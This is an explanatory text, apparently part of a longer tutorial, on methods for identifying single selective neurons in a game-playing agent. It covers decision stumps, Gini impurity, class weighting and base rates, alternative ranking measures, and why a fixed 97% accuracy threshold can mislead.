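To make these recordings, the researcher saves the agent's complete recurrent state and external memory shortly before the flag changes hands, then replays the same frames and actions several times, changing only the icon. Each replay should start from the saved state. Atrey and colleagues warn that repeated interventions would not work well on recurrent agents, which can remember earlier ones. Replacing the icon with the game's own icon for a different status is better than covering it with a grey box, which the network has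 never seen. As a control, the researcher can change the shield indicator instead, which should not affect a flag neuron.

The reward input can also reveal that opponents have picked up the flag, so some replays should run with it set to zero. Dwivedi and colleagues used a similar method on agents that had both a camera and a sensor giving the distance and direction to their target. Even untrained networks appeared to encode which nearby places the agent could reach. When the researchers replaced the sensor's readings with noise, places in view became easier to predict than places out of view. When they blanked the image instead, places behind the agent became the easier ones to predict, possibly because a change in the target's distance reveals where the agent has just been.

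### Negative examples and rare events

The steps at which a feature is false determine which rival explanations a stump can rule out. Gurnee and colleagues make the same point about language models. In ordinary play, our flag is at base in most steps where "an opponent holds our flag" is false. Those steps can't distinguish this feature from "our flag is away from base", because both are false. The two features differ only when the flag is lying on the ground after someone has tagged the carrier.

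Suppose that over 100 matches an opponent holds the flag on 45,000 steps and the flag lies on the ground on 4,500. A neuron that is active whenever the flag is away from base predicts "an opponent holds the flag" with 99% accuracy, because it is wrong only on the 4,500 steps when the flag is on the ground. If the researcher instead builds a smaller set from 13,500 positive steps and 4,500 steps from each of three negative groups: the flag at base with no opponent near, the flag at base with an opponent in view, and the flag on the ground, the same neuron is wrong on 4,500 of 27,000 steps, and its accuracy drops to 83%.

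For each alternative feature that a neuron might be tracking, the dataset needs negative examples where that feature is present but the target feature is absent. If the flag were on the ground in every negative step, a neuron that detects "someone is carrying a flag" could be mistaken for one that detects the target feature.
Including steps where a teammate carries the other team's flag while the agent's own flag is at base would help distinguish the two. Accuracy on a set built this way does not measure accuracy in ordinary play, so it is worth keeping the full recording and reporting both.

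Rare events produce few positive examples. If the agent loses the flag to a tag three times per match and the label lasts one step, 100 matches contain only 300 positive steps. Labelling the whole second from the tag onwards raises this to 4,500 at 15 steps per second, but there are still only 300 events, and neighbouring steps are nearly identical. The longer label also defines a different feature, closer to "I was recently tagged while carrying the flag". Recording more matches, or staging the event from many different saved games, adds more varied examples.

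Some researchers drop features that rarely change. Anand and colleagues removed any variable with an entropy (a measure of how varied its values are) below 0.6. If that figure is in bits, the rule would remove every yes-or-no feature that is true on less than about 15% of steps. Such a filter is reasonable for a benchmark that compares many networks, but in a search for selective neurons it would remove many of the events that matter most in a match.

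## Fitting the stump and choosing the neuron

Once the table of activations and labels is ready, fitting the stump takes a few lines of code. Two reasonable definitions of the "best" split can lead to different neurons from the same recording.

The method is much older than its use on neural networks. Breiman, Friedman, Olshen and Stone set out the standard version in their 1984 book *Classification and Regression Trees*. Their algorithm, CART, splits the data on one variable and one threshold, then splits each part again. A stump stops after the first split. In *Induction of One-Level Decision Trees*, Iba and Langley (1992) derived a stump's expected accuracy when one variable determines the label and the rest are irrelevant, based on the number of examples, the number of irrelevant variables and the amount of noise. Searching for a flag neuron is a similar problem, with one relevant neuron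 among hundreds of others.

### The search, step by step

Gini impurity measures how mixed a group of steps is. If a share p of the group is positive (the feature is true), then

Gini = 2p(1 − p)

This is the chance that two steps drawn at random from the group, with replacement, have different labels. It is 0 when all the labels agree and 0.5 when they are evenly divided. A threshold creates two groups, and the score of the split is their average impurity, weighted by size:

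impurity of split = (n_low / n) × Gini(low) + (n_high / n) × Gini(high)

The search then runs as follows:

1. Sort the recorded steps by one neuron's activation.
2. Put a candidate threshold halfway between each pair of neighbouring activations that differ.
3. Compute the weighted impurity of the two sides for each candidate, and keep the lowest.
4. Repeat for every neuron.
5. Return the neuron and threshold with the lowest impurity overall, and label each side with its majority answer.

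scikit-learn's *Decision Trees*, the guide to a widely used Python library, describes the same exhaustive search over midpoints. Midpoints are enough because moving the threshold between two neighbouring activations doesn't change which steps fall on each side.

A side with a positives and b negatives contributes 2ab / (n(a + b)) to the score, so the computer only has to keep running counts as the threshold moves up:

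```
P = number of steps where the feature is true
N = n - P
w1, w0 = 1, 1                  # plain Gini
# w1, w0 = n/(2P), n/(2N)      # classes weighted equally

for each neuron j:
    best[j] = infinity
    order = steps sorted by the activation of neuron j
    a, b = 0, 0                # positives and negatives below
    for i = 1 to n-1:
        if feature is true at order[i]: a = a + w1
        else:                           b = b + w0
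        lo = activation of j at order[i]
        hi = activation of j at order[i+1]
        if lo == hi: continue  # no threshold fits between them
        c, d = w1*P - a, w0*N - b
        impurity = (2/n) * (a*b/(a+b) + c*d/(c+d))
        if impurity < best[j]:
            best[j] = impurity
            threshold[j] = (lo + hi) / 2
            counts[j] = a, b, c, d

print neurons in order of best[j], with thresholds and counts
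```

Sorting takes most of the time. For H neurons and n steps, it takes time of order H n log n, and the scan adds H n. An agent with 512 neurons and a recording of 450,000 steps gives about 230 million activations, which fit in a gigabyte of memory as 32-bit numbers, so an exact search is practical on a laptop. The sorted order doesn't depend on the labels, so someone testing 200 features can sort once and repeat only the scan. Calling a library separately for each feature would repeat the sort every time.

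To fit a stump in scikit-learn, the only default that has to change is the maximum depth, which is set with `max_depth=1`. According to the *DecisionTreeClassifier* reference page, Gini is the default criterion, but the default tree keeps growing until every group is pure or too small to split.

### One recording, two winners

Suppose a recording has 1,000 steps and the feature is true on 100 of them. Before any split, the impurity is 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18. Two invented neurons, each at its best threshold, divide the steps like this:

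| | Neuron A | Neuron B |
|---|---|---|
| Positives above the threshold | 80 | 100 |
| Negatives above the threshold | 20 | 100 |
| Positives below the threshold | 20 | 0 |
| Negatives below the threshold | 880 | 800 |
| Impurity, plain | 0.071 | 0.100 |
| Impurity, classes weighted equally | 0.188 | 0.100 |
| Accuracy | 96% | 90% |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.889 | 0.944 |

Balanced accuracy is the mean of the accuracy on positive steps and the accuracy on negative steps. For neuron A, the upper side holds a tenth of the steps and is 80% positive, and the lower side is about 2.2% positive:

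0.1 × 2(0.8)(0.2) + 0.9 × 2(0.022)(0.978) = 0.032 + 0.039 = 0.071

For neuron B, the lower side is pure and contributes nothing, so the score comes from the evenly mixed upper side and equals 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.100. Plain Gini therefore ranks A first.

Neuron B's balanced accuracy is 0.944 only if its upper side, which has 100 steps of each kind, is labelled "yes". In a tie, scikit-learn picks the class with the lowest index, which is "no" if the labels are 0 for false and 1 for true. The fitted stump would then predict "no" on every step. Its accuracy would still be 90%, but its balanced accuracy would fall to 0.5, even though the neuron is above its threshold on every positive step.

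Weighting the classes equally reverses the ranking and puts neuron B clearly ahead of neuron A. The library's "balanced" option gives each step a weight of n divided by twice the number of steps in its class. Here, a positive step counts as 1,000 / 200 = 5 and a negative step as 1,000 / 1,800 ≈ 0.56, so each class has a total weight of 500. The weighted impurity before splitting is 0.5. Neuron A's 20 missed positives now have a total weight of 100, and its impurity after the split rises to 0.188. Neuron B's upper side holds 500 units of positive weight and 56 of negative weight, so the two classes are no longer tied there. Its impurity is 0.9 × 0.1 × 2 × 0.556 = 0.100, which equals its plain score by coincidence.

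### When to weight the classes

A little algebra shows what the weights change. Let t be the share of positive steps above the threshold (the hit rate) and f the share of negative steps above it (the false-alarm rate). With equal class weights,

impurity = tf / (t + f) + (1 − t)(1 − f) / (2 − t − f)

The base rate no longer appears here, but it remains in plain Gini, where it can determine which neuron ranks first. If A and B keep their hit and false-alarm rates while the feature becomes more common, plain Gini ranks A first up to a base rate of about 25% and B first above that. A researcher who recorded the same agent against stronger opponents, who take the flag more often, could therefore get a different "flag neuron" even though neither neuron had changed.

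Jaderberg and colleagues specify Gini impurity and mention no class weights for the stumps, so they probably used unweighted impurity. This weighting makes the selected neurons harder to compare across agents, because agents play different matches, in which the game-state features have different base rates. The scikit-learn documentation recommends balancing the classes before fitting any tree, since a dominant class otherwise biases it. Gurnee and colleagues used balanced weights for all the classifiers in their search for single neurons in language models.

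Balancing the classes is less reliable when the feature is rare. If only 300 of 450,000 steps are positive, each positive step weighs as much as 1,499 negative ones, so a few unusual events can determine which neuron is chosen. The chosen neuron may also respond to much more than the feature. Half of the steps on which neuron B is above its threshold are negative, so calling it a "flag neuron" would overstate its selectivity.

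It makes sense to run both the balanced and unweighted versions. If they select the same neuron, the weighting doesn't matter. If they select different neurons, the four counts in the table above show why, and a report should give those counts for both. After a balanced fit, the library's `score` function still returns ordinary accuracy unless the user passes it weights too, so a neuron chosen for balanced separation can fail a 97% accuracy test that a different neuron would have passed.

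The choice of impurity measure can matter as well. Google's *Exact splitter for binary classification with numerical features* describes the same sort-and-scan search with information gain, which uses Shannon entropy in place of Gini:

entropy = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

In the example above, without class weights, the average entropy is 0.211 bits for neuron A and 0.200 bits for neuron B, so B is slightly better by this measure. Entropy rewards a completely pure side more than Gini does. The two measures usually agree when one neuron is far ahead of the rest, but a claim that a neuron is "the most selective" is incomplete without the criterion used to select it.

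### Why not choose by accuracy?

Choosing the neuron with the fewest errors might be simpler, since the final test in the capture-the-flag protocol is accuracy. *Very Simple Classification Rules Perform Well on Most Commonly Used Datasets* (Holte, 1993) does this with a program called 1R, which finds the best rule on each variable and keeps the one with the lowest error rate on the training data.

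Error rates don't capture some real separation. In the example, always answering "no" makes 100 errors, and so does the stump on neuron B, even though the stump never misses a positive and correctly rules out 800 steps. Gini impurity reflects this separation, falling from 0.18 to 0.10.

Choosing a neuron by Gini and then testing it by accuracy can discard a neuron that would have passed. Suppose another recording has 100 positives in 1,000 steps. Neuron C is above its threshold on all 100 positives and on 35 negatives. Neuron D is above its threshold on 72 positives and no negatives.

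| | Errors | Accuracy | Plain impurity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron C | 35 false alarms | 96.5% | 0.052 |
| Neuron D | 28 misses | 97.2% | 0.054 |

The search returns C, which fails the 97% test, so the researcher concludes that the agent has no distinctly selective neuron for this feature, even though D would have passed. The number of selective neurons that Jaderberg and colleagues found could therefore be slightly too low. Researchers can easily avoid this error by computing the accuracy of every neuron's best stump, not only that of the neuron the search returns.

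Holte's results also help in judging how surprising a good stump is. He compared 1R with C4, a program that builds full decision trees, on 16 commonly used datasets. On 14 of them, a rule using one variable was on average only 3.1 percentage points less accurate on unseen data. On the other two it did far worse, scoring 67.6% against C4's 99.2% in one case. Elomaa (1994), in *In Defense of C4.5*, replied that the small differences were still significant and that one-level trees had several other deficiencies. Even so, one column of a table fairly often predicts a label almost as well as all of them together. The analogy to neurons is loose, because people presumably recorded the variables in those datasets expecting them to be useful, and nobody picked the neurons that way.

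### What one threshold can and can't find

A stump depends only on the order of a neuron's activations, so the neurons don't need to be standardised first, and a neuron that varies between 0.01 and 0.02 can rank above one that varies between −1 and 1. The threshold does change with the scale. The midpoint between two activations before a tanh doesn't map exactly onto the midpoint after it, so a new step that falls between the two activations could get a different label. With hundreds of thousands of steps, the gap between those activations is usually tiny.

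Reversing the order of a neuron's values doesn't change the score either. The majority on each side of the threshold determines that side's label, so a neuron that is high except when a teammate holds the flag scores as well as one that is high only when a teammate holds it. The direction is still worth recording, because setting the neuron to a "flag held" value in a later experiment requires knowing whether that value is high or low.

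A decision stump can miss neurons that signal a feature with middling activations, because it has only one threshold. For example, a neuron might be near −1 while the agent's flag is at base, near 0 while an opponent holds it, and near 1 while it is on the ground. Suppose these situations occur in 600, 200 and 200 of 1,000 steps. Two thresholds, at −0.5 and 0.5, would identify "an opponent holds my flag" perfectly. The best single threshold, at −0.5, leaves 200 positives mixed with 200 negatives on the upper side, so the stump is right 80% of the time, no better than always answering "no". A stump on the same neuron would identify "my flag is at base" perfectly.

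Holte's 1R can find such a neuron because it divides each variable into as many intervals as it needs. To limit overfitting, it requires every interval except the last to contain more than a minimum number of examples of one class, usually six. That minimum is far too low for a game recording, where six consecutive steps at 15 per second cover less than half a second of a single event. Requiring each interval to contain steps from many different matches would work better. A second split on the same neuron also works, but the tree then no longer has depth one. Before trying either method, it is worth plotting the activations in each game situation, because a plot makes a middle cluster easy to see.

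### Ties and near-ties

A fitted stump contains only the selected neuron and no information about the others. If that neuron's impurity is 0.0710, the output is the same whether the runner-up's is 0.0712 or 0.15. In the first case, another hundred matches could easily reverse the ranking.

Exact ties are also possible, and they become more likely as the neurons get better, because any two neurons that separate the feature perfectly both have an impurity of zero. scikit-learn checks the columns in a random order, and *How does the random state influence the decision tree splits?* (Lemaître, 2018) explains that it keeps the first of the tied columns it checks. Fixing the random seed makes the result repeatable, but the choice between the tied neurons is still arbitrary.

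The capture-the-flag protocol returns one neuron per feature, so it would have returned only one even if ten neurons had tracked "my teammate holds the flag" with more than 97% accuracy. The count of four highly selective neurons in the full agent could therefore miss any number of near-duplicates. The stump search alone also can't show that a single neuron came to represent a feature, because that depends on how the next-best neurons scored.

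The search has already computed every neuron's best score, so printing a ranked list takes almost no extra computation. In scikit-learn, the simplest way to get these scores is to fit a separate stump to each column. Twenty rows with the impurity, threshold, direction and four counts are enough to show whether one neuron stands out, a small group does, or the scores decline gradually.

### Other ways to rank single neurons

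The stump is one of several ways to rank neurons. The simplest alternative is the **difference of class means**, the gap in average activation that the neural response maps show. It needs no sorting, but it favours neurons whose activations have a wide range. Dividing by the neuron's spread largely fixes this. A standard way to do so is the F-statistic, which compares the variation between the two classes with the variation within them.

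The **area under the ROC curve** (the curve of hits against false alarms) is the chance that the neuron's activation is higher on a random positive step than on a random negative one, with ties counting as half. Like the stump, it depends only on the order of the activations, but it summarises all thresholds, while a stump uses only one. Suppose one neuron puts 90% of positives above every negative and the other 10% below every negative. Its area is 0.90, and its best balanced accuracy is 0.95. In a second neuron, the activations on positives and negatives form overlapping bell curves of equal width, with an area of 0.95 but a best balanced accuracy of only 0.88. A balanced stump therefore ranks the first neuron higher, despite its smaller area. The stump's ranking is more useful for finding a neuron that behaves like a switch, although the positives that the first neuron misses need an explanation.

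**Mutual information** measures how many bits of information the activation provides about the label. It can detect middle-range neurons because it makes no assumption about which activations go with "true", but it has to be estimated from the data when activations are continuous. Gurnee and colleagues used a nearest-neighbour approximation, which took about 110 times as long as the difference of means.

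The last method fits a linear probe to all the neurons with an **L1 penalty**, a term proportional to the sum of the weights' absolute values, which pushes many weights to zero. It then picks the neuron with the largest remaining weight. This can pick the wrong neuron because a neuron's weight in the probe doesn't measure how well it predicts the feature alone. If neuron 1 carries the flag signal plus some background variation, and neuron 2 carries only that background, the probe can subtract neuron 2 from neuron 1 to isolate the signal. Neuron 2 then gets a large weight although it contains no information about the flag. The penalty also makes the result depend on each neuron's scale, since a neuron with a small range needs a larger weight to have the same effect.

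| Ranking rule | Depends on the neuron's scale? | Depends on the base rate? | Finds middle-range neurons? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stump, plain Gini | No | Yes | No |
| Stump, classes weighted equally | No | No | No |
| Difference of class means | Yes | No | No |
| Area under the ROC curve | No | No | No |
| Mutual information | No, apart from estimation error | Yes | Yes |
| Largest weight in an L1 probe | Yes, unless standardised | Somewhat, unless the classes are weighted | No |

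All six can find neurons that switch off, if the researcher ignores the sign of the mean difference or weight and treats an area of 0.1 the same as 0.9.

Gurnee and colleagues compared several of these rules across more than 100 text features and seven language models. They used each rule to choose a neuron, trained a one-neuron classifier on it, and measured the classifier's F1 score on unseen text. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of predicted positives that are correct) and recall (the share of actual positives that the classifier identifies).

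| Rule for choosing the neuron | Average F1, one neuron | Average F1, eight neurons | Runtime in seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of class means | 0.832 | 0.890 | 0.29 |
| F-statistic | 0.832 | 0.890 | 0.30 |
| Mutual information | 0.831 | 0.886 | 32.2 |
| L1 probe | 0.818 | 0.906 | 7.8 |
| Random choice | 0.573 | 0.755 | 0.26 |

The L1 probe was the weakest of the real methods for one neuron and the best in this table for eight, as expected, since it scores neurons by their contribution to a group. The other methods performed almost equally well. Similarly, even when Holte used the test data to pick the best of 1R's rules, accuracy on his datasets rose by only 3.6 percentage points on average. He expected better selection rules to bring modest gains on most datasets.

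The language-model comparison has two limitations. Gurnee and colleagues first reduced each layer to the 1,024 neurons with the largest difference of means, so the other rules could not choose a neuron that the difference-of-means rule had ranked low. Similar average scores also don't imply that the rules chose the same neurons. Two neurons with equal scores are interchangeable for prediction, but someone who plans to study or alter a particular neuron needs to know which one it is.

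As a compromise, they suggest filtering with a fast rule and then applying a more exact one to the neurons that remain. This is unnecessary for a few hundred LSTM neurons, but it would help with a network like the Sokoban one, where recording all 36,864 candidates for 450,000 steps would produce about 66 gigabytes of activations. The means and spreads can be computed in one pass, without holding the recording in memory, and the stump search can then run on the thousand or so best neurons. The filter should use the difference of means divided by the spread, because the raw difference would throw out clean neurons with a narrow range.

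## What an accuracy threshold shows

After ranking the neurons, a researcher still has to decide whether the best one is accurate enough to call selective. The 97% threshold that Jaderberg and colleagues set allows about 13,500 errors in 450,000 steps, or 15 minutes of errors in 500 minutes of play. How serious those errors are depends on how long the feature was true. A neuron that meets the threshold tracked the feature closely if a teammate held the flag for 250 minutes, but it may have missed the feature entirely if a teammate held the flag for only 15.

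### The same 97% at different base rates

A stump's errors are either misses (the feature is true but the stump predicts "no"), which lower recall, or false alarms (the feature is false but it predicts "yes"), which lower precision. The table shows how low recall and precision can fall for a stump that makes 13,500 errors.

| Base rate | Steps where the feature is true | Recall if every error is a miss | Precision if every error is a false alarm |
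|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 13,500 | 0% | 50% |
| 5% | 22,500 | 40% | 63% |
| 10% | 45,000 | 70% | 77% |
| 20% | 90,000 | 85% | 87% |
| 50% | 225,000 | 94% | 94% |

At a base rate of 10%, a neuron can miss 30% of the positive steps and still reach 97% accuracy. Always answering "no" passes the 97% threshold if the base rate is below 3%, as does always answering "yes" if the base rate is above 97%.

It is more informative to compare the stump with the best constant guess. Suppose the feature is true on P steps and false on N. A constant guess gives the more common answer every time, so it is wrong on min(P, N) steps. The share of those errors that the stump removes is

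(min(P, N) − errors) / min(P, N) = 1 − errors / min(P, N)

Statisticians call this kind of measure a proportional reduction in error. It is 1 for a perfect stump and 0 for one that makes as many errors as the constant guess. For a stump with 13,500 errors, it is 1 − 13,500/45,000 = 0.70 at a base rate of 10%, and 1 − 13,500/225,000 = 0.94 at 50%. To remove 94% of the errors at a base rate of 10%, a stump would need 99.4% accuracy. A single cut-off of 97% is therefore much stricter for common features than for rare ones.

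### A stump that never predicts "yes"

For a rare feature, a stump can pass without ever predicting that the feature is true. Suppose a recording has 10,000 steps, the feature is true on 200 of them, and the best split looks like this:

| | Feature true | Feature false |
|---|---|---|
| Above the threshold | 120 | 180 |
| Below the threshold | 80 | 9,620 |

"No" is the majority answer on both sides of the split, so the stump predicts "no" everywhere. Its accuracy is 98% and its recall is zero. The search can still return this split because it lowers Gini impurity from 0.039 to 0.030.

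The neuron does carry information about the feature, which is true on 40% of the steps above the threshold and on less than 1% of those below. If we relabel the upper side "yes", the stump finds 60% of the positives and 40% of its "yes" predictions are right. Its accuracy drops to 97.4%, so the more useful stump has the lower accuracy. Both versions pass the 97% test. Weighting the classes during fitting would have labelled the upper side "yes", but printing each side's label is useful whatever the weights.

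A similar case comes from image recognition. *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs* (Gale, Martin and colleagues, 2020) compared several measures of selectivity on AlexNet, an image network from 2012. One neuron looked like a detector for Monarch butterflies because 59 of the 60 images that activated it most strongly were Monarchs, a precision of 0.98. However, the data contained 1,241 Monarchs, so a threshold that selects only those 60 images misses 95% of the Monarchs.

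There were 721,536 images, so a stump with this threshold would be 99.84% accurate. Always answering "not a Monarch" would be 99.83% accurate, so using the neuron would reduce the number of errors by less than 5%.

### Testing the measures with wrong labels

Since the same neuron can look excellent or poor depending on the measure, it would help to know which measures to trust. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, tested 18 of them by deliberately spoiling the labels. They started with a neuron and the labels for the feature that describes it best, and then made two changes separately:

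- **Missing labels:** they switched a random half of the positive labels to negative. This imitates a description that is too narrow, such as "dog" for a neuron that responds to all pets.
- **Extra labels:** they switched random negative labels to positive until there were twice as many positives. This imitates a description that is too broad, such as "animal" for the same neuron.

A good measure should give a lower score after either change. Each measure runs from 0 to 1, and Oikarinen and colleagues counted a drop if the score fell by more than 0.001. A measure passed if its score dropped for more than 90% of neurons in both tests. They ran the tests in eight settings on real neurons and linear probes from image and language models, and also on simulated neurons that matched their feature perfectly.

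The paper evaluates descriptions of neurons, so it treats the neuron's activity as the truth and the label as a prediction of it. A stump instead predicts the label from the neuron's activity, which swaps precision and recall and also changes balanced accuracy and the area under the ROC curve (AUC). The table uses the meanings that apply to a stump, so its names for the measures can differ from the paper's. The percentages are averages over the eight settings.

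| Measure, as applied to a stump | Name in the paper | Score dropped with missing labels | Score dropped with extra labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Accuracy | 23.79% | 70.37% |
| Precision | Recall | 98.66% | 0.00% |
| Recall | Precision | 45.73% | 99.81% |
| Balanced accuracy | Inverse balanced accuracy | 64.18% | 99.50% |
| AUC | Inverse AUC | 52.81% | 99.99% |
| F1 score | F1 score | 93.68% | 99.82% |
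| Intersection over union (IoU) | IoU | 93.62% | 99.81% |
| Correlation | Correlation | 99.41% | 99.92% |
| Cosine similarity | Cosine | 99.45% | 99.26% |

IoU is the number of steps where the feature is true and the neuron is active, divided by the number where at least one of these holds. Cosine similarity is like correlation, but without subtracting the means first.

The four measures at the bottom of the table passed, as did AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve. Under the paper's definitions, AUC and balanced accuracy failed the extra-labels test, with drops for 59.18% and 53.67% of neurons respectively. Their stump versions failed the missing-labels test instead. The stump version of AUPRC was borderline, because it failed only for simulated neurons active about half the time.

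Accuracy counts wrong steps as a share of all steps, so it changes little when a rare feature is mislabeled. If a neuron matches its feature perfectly and the base rate is γ, removing half of the positive labels lowers its accuracy by γ/2, and doubling them lowers it by γ. For a feature that is true on 2% of steps, accuracy falls from 100% to 99% with missing labels and to 98% with extra ones. Both pass the 97% test, so the neuron would still count as distinctly selective. The test would reject it only if the base rate was at least 6% with missing labels, or at least 3% with extra ones.

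Balanced accuracy and AUC overstate how selective a neuron is for a rare feature because they compare false alarms with the number of negative steps, which is huge. Suppose a feature is true on 4,500 of 450,000 steps, and a neuron is active on all of those and on 4,500 others. The feature is absent on half of the steps where the neuron is active, but the false-alarm rate is only 1%, so the balanced accuracy is 0.995. The Monarch neuron shows the same problem in real data. Its activation was above zero for 1,169 of the 1,241 Monarchs and for more than 120,000 other images. A stump with its threshold just above zero would have a balanced accuracy of about 0.89 and a precision of about 1%.

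F1 and IoU pass because they ignore the steps on which the feature is false and the neuron is inactive, so a large number of easy negatives can't raise the score. Either change lowers a perfect neuron's F1 by a third and its IoU by half, whatever the base rate. Because F1 = 2 × IoU / (1 + IoU), the two always rank neurons in the same order, and only one needs to be reported. Correlation also passes. It counts the easy negatives but adjusts for how rarely the feature is true. For a rare feature, either change lowers the correlation from 1 to about 0.71.

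The accuracy results depend heavily on how rare the features were. Nearly all of accuracy's 23.79% comes from two settings that used features of birds, each present in at least 5% of the images. When labels were missing, accuracy dropped for 87% and 100% of neurons in those two settings, but for fewer than 2% in the other six. Accuracy is therefore a reasonable measure for "my teammate holds the flag" if that is true for a fifth of the match, but a very poor one for a rare event such as "I was just tagged while carrying the flag".

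Passing both tests is also only a minimal requirement, as Oikarinen and colleagues point out. In another experiment, they took neurons whose correct descriptions they already knew and checked whether each measure scored those descriptions above incorrect ones. Correlation did best, cosine similarity came second, and accuracy was in the lower half. Most of these neurons were in a network's final layer, so the ranking may not hold for a recurrent hidden state. When the researchers added 1 to every activation, cosine similarity almost completely lost its ability to pick out the correct descriptions, while the other measures' results didn't change.

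### What each measure is still good for

Accuracy is easy to convert into minutes of error. It is also a fair way to compare two neurons on the same feature and recording if the feature is not rare.

Balanced accuracy and AUC are useful for comparing agents that play different matches because, unlike F1, they don't depend on the base rate. A neuron that is above its threshold on 95% of positive steps and 2% of negative ones has an F1 of 0.96 if the feature is true half the time, and 0.82 if it is true 5% of the time. F1 also depends on which answer counts as positive. If a feature is true on 90% of steps, always answering "yes" gives an F1 of 0.95, so it is safer to treat the rarer answer as the positive one.

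Precision and recall are poor scores on their own but useful for working out what a neuron responds to. Gurnee and colleagues used them this way in language models. High recall with low precision suggests that the neuron responds to something broader than the label, or to several unrelated things. One such neuron was active on every passive verb but also on neighbouring prepositions and some participles. Low recall with high precision suggests that the neuron responds to something narrower than the label. One such neuron was active on most verbs but not on passive ones.

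The choice of steps matters as much as the choice of measure. Some studies score a neuron on a sample where half the examples are the ones that activate it most. When Oikarinen and colleagues computed correlation on samples like this, it failed the extra-labels test because the score dropped for only 60.26% of neurons. Such samples contain too few of the moments when the feature is true and the neuron is inactive.

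### "Active if and only if"

Jaderberg and colleagues describe their teammate neuron as active "if and only if" the teammate holds the flag. This implies 100% recall, since the neuron is always active when the teammate holds the flag, and 100% precision, since it is never active otherwise.

An accuracy above 97% doesn't establish that a neuron is active whenever the teammate holds the flag, or that the teammate holds the flag whenever the neuron is active. If the teammate holds the flag 10% of the time, a neuron that passes the threshold may be inactive for nearly 30% of that time. Alternatively, the teammate may be without the flag for up to 23% of the time the neuron is active. The paper's main figure gives the accuracy of each neuron it plots, but accuracy doesn't show how the errors divide between these two kinds.

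Some researchers apply the literal standard. Gale and colleagues tested whether a neuron's activation was higher for every image of one class than for any image outside it, which is the same as requiring a stump with no errors. None of the 5,210 AlexNet neurons they examined met this standard. They also used a graded version, which measures the share of a class's images that activate the neuron more strongly than every image from other classes. The best neuron scored 8%. Earlier studies, however, had found neurons that met the full standard in small recurrent networks trained to recall several words at once.

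For a game-playing agent, however, the literal standard is probably too strict. A neuron may need a few steps to respond when the flag changes hands, and a researcher would reasonably accept that delay. With 20 switches per match, a delay of just under half a second at each one would produce the full 3% error allowed. A neuron that responds instantly almost every time but misses one nine-second flag run in every match would also reach 3%, but only the delayed neuron fits "if and only if" well enough in ordinary language.

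To tell these cases apart, the researcher can record how long before each error the feature last changed. Errors caused by delay will cluster just after the changes. Counting whole events also helps, for example by measuring the share of flag runs during which the neuron was above its threshold at least 90% of the time.

### Sudden appearances

A hard cut-off can make gradual learning look sudden. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the mechanism with a score that rises smoothly with a model's scale s:

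z = a log s + b

If researchers report only whether z exceeds a threshold, the result jumps from 0 to 1 at the threshold, even though nothing special happens there.

The same can happen as an agent plays more training matches. Suppose a neuron's stump is 95.5% accurate after 45,000 matches and gains 0.7 percentage points each time the number of matches doubles. It reaches 96.2% at 90,000 matches and 96.9% at 180,000, passes the 97% threshold just before 200,000, and ends at 97.8% after 450,000. A researcher counting distinctly selective neurons would find none at 45,000 matches and one at 200,000, which fits the pattern in the capture-the-flag study.

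Researchers have long debated this effect in language models. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that abilities can seem to appear suddenly in larger models because of the choice of metric. According to *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025), they also accepted that some jumps could be genuine and encouraged researchers to look inside the models.

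Some jumps seem to remain when the metric changes. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) found that the scores of models trained from different random starting points fell into separate clusters, even on a continuous measure of error. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the debate, also concludes that continuous metrics smooth out some jumps but not all. The flag neuron's appearance could therefore reflect a real reorganisation of the network, but the 97% threshold can't show whether it does.

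A better test would use the same continuous measure, such as AUC, to score the best single neuron and a linear probe on the whole hidden state at many points in training. If the agent gradually concentrates the information in one neuron, the gap between the two scores will shrink gradually. If it reorganises, the single neuron's score will jump while the probe's score stays about the same.

All of these scores should come from the same set of game situations, because the base rate can change as the agent improves. Suppose that throughout training, a neuron is above its threshold on 90% of the steps when opponents hold the agent's flag and on 2% of the other steps. When opponents hold the flag 20% of the time, the neuron's stump is 96.4% accurate. If the agent learns to defend better and they hold it only 10% of the time, accuracy rises to 97.2% and the neuron becomes "distinctly selective",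 even though its response to the feature hasn't changed.

### Counting the neurons that pass

The number of selective neurons in an agent also depends on the accuracy cut-off. Suppose agent A's best neurons for different features have accuracies of 99.1%, 98.2%, 97.4% and 97.1%, and agent B's have 98.9%, 98.4%, 96.9%, 96.8% and 96.6%. With a cut-off of 97%, A has four selective neurons and B has two, the same counts as for the full capture-the-flag agent and the simpler one. With a cut-off of 96.5%, A still has four but B has five. With a cut-off of 98%, each has two.

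These accuracies are invented, and the real ones may be far from the cut-off. Still, Jaderberg and colleagues don't explain why they chose 97%, and the counts alone can't show whether another cut-off would have changed the comparison. Listing the best neuron's accuracy for every feature, including those for which no neuron passed, would show this. A plot of the number of passing neurons against the cut-off is also useful. If one agent has more passing neurons at every reasonable cut-off, the comparison doesn't depend on the researcher's choice.

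### What to report

The most useful thing to publish is the confusion table, which counts the steps in each combination of label and prediction. Here is an invented one for "my teammate holds the flag" over 100 matches:

| | Feature true | Feature false |
|---|---|---|
| Stump predicts "yes" | 48,600 | 4,050 |
| Stump predicts "no" | 5,400 | 391,950 |

From these four numbers a reader can work out the rest:

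| Measure | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 54,000 / 450,000 | 12% |
| Accuracy | 440,550 / 450,000 | 97.9% |
| Precision | 48,600 / 52,650 | 92.3% |
| Recall | 48,600 / 54,000 | 90.0% |
| F1 score | 97,200 / 106,650 | 0.91 |
| Share of the constant guess's errors removed | 1 − 9,450 / 54,000 | 0.83 |

Stating the base rate, precision and recall next to the accuracy still makes sense, since few readers will calculate them from the four counts. The counts also let a reader predict how the stump would do elsewhere. Here, the neuron is above the stump's threshold on 90% of positive steps and about 1% of negative ones. If those rates stayed the same in matches where a teammate held the flag half the time, the stump would be only 94.5% accurate and the neuron would no longer count as distinctly selective.

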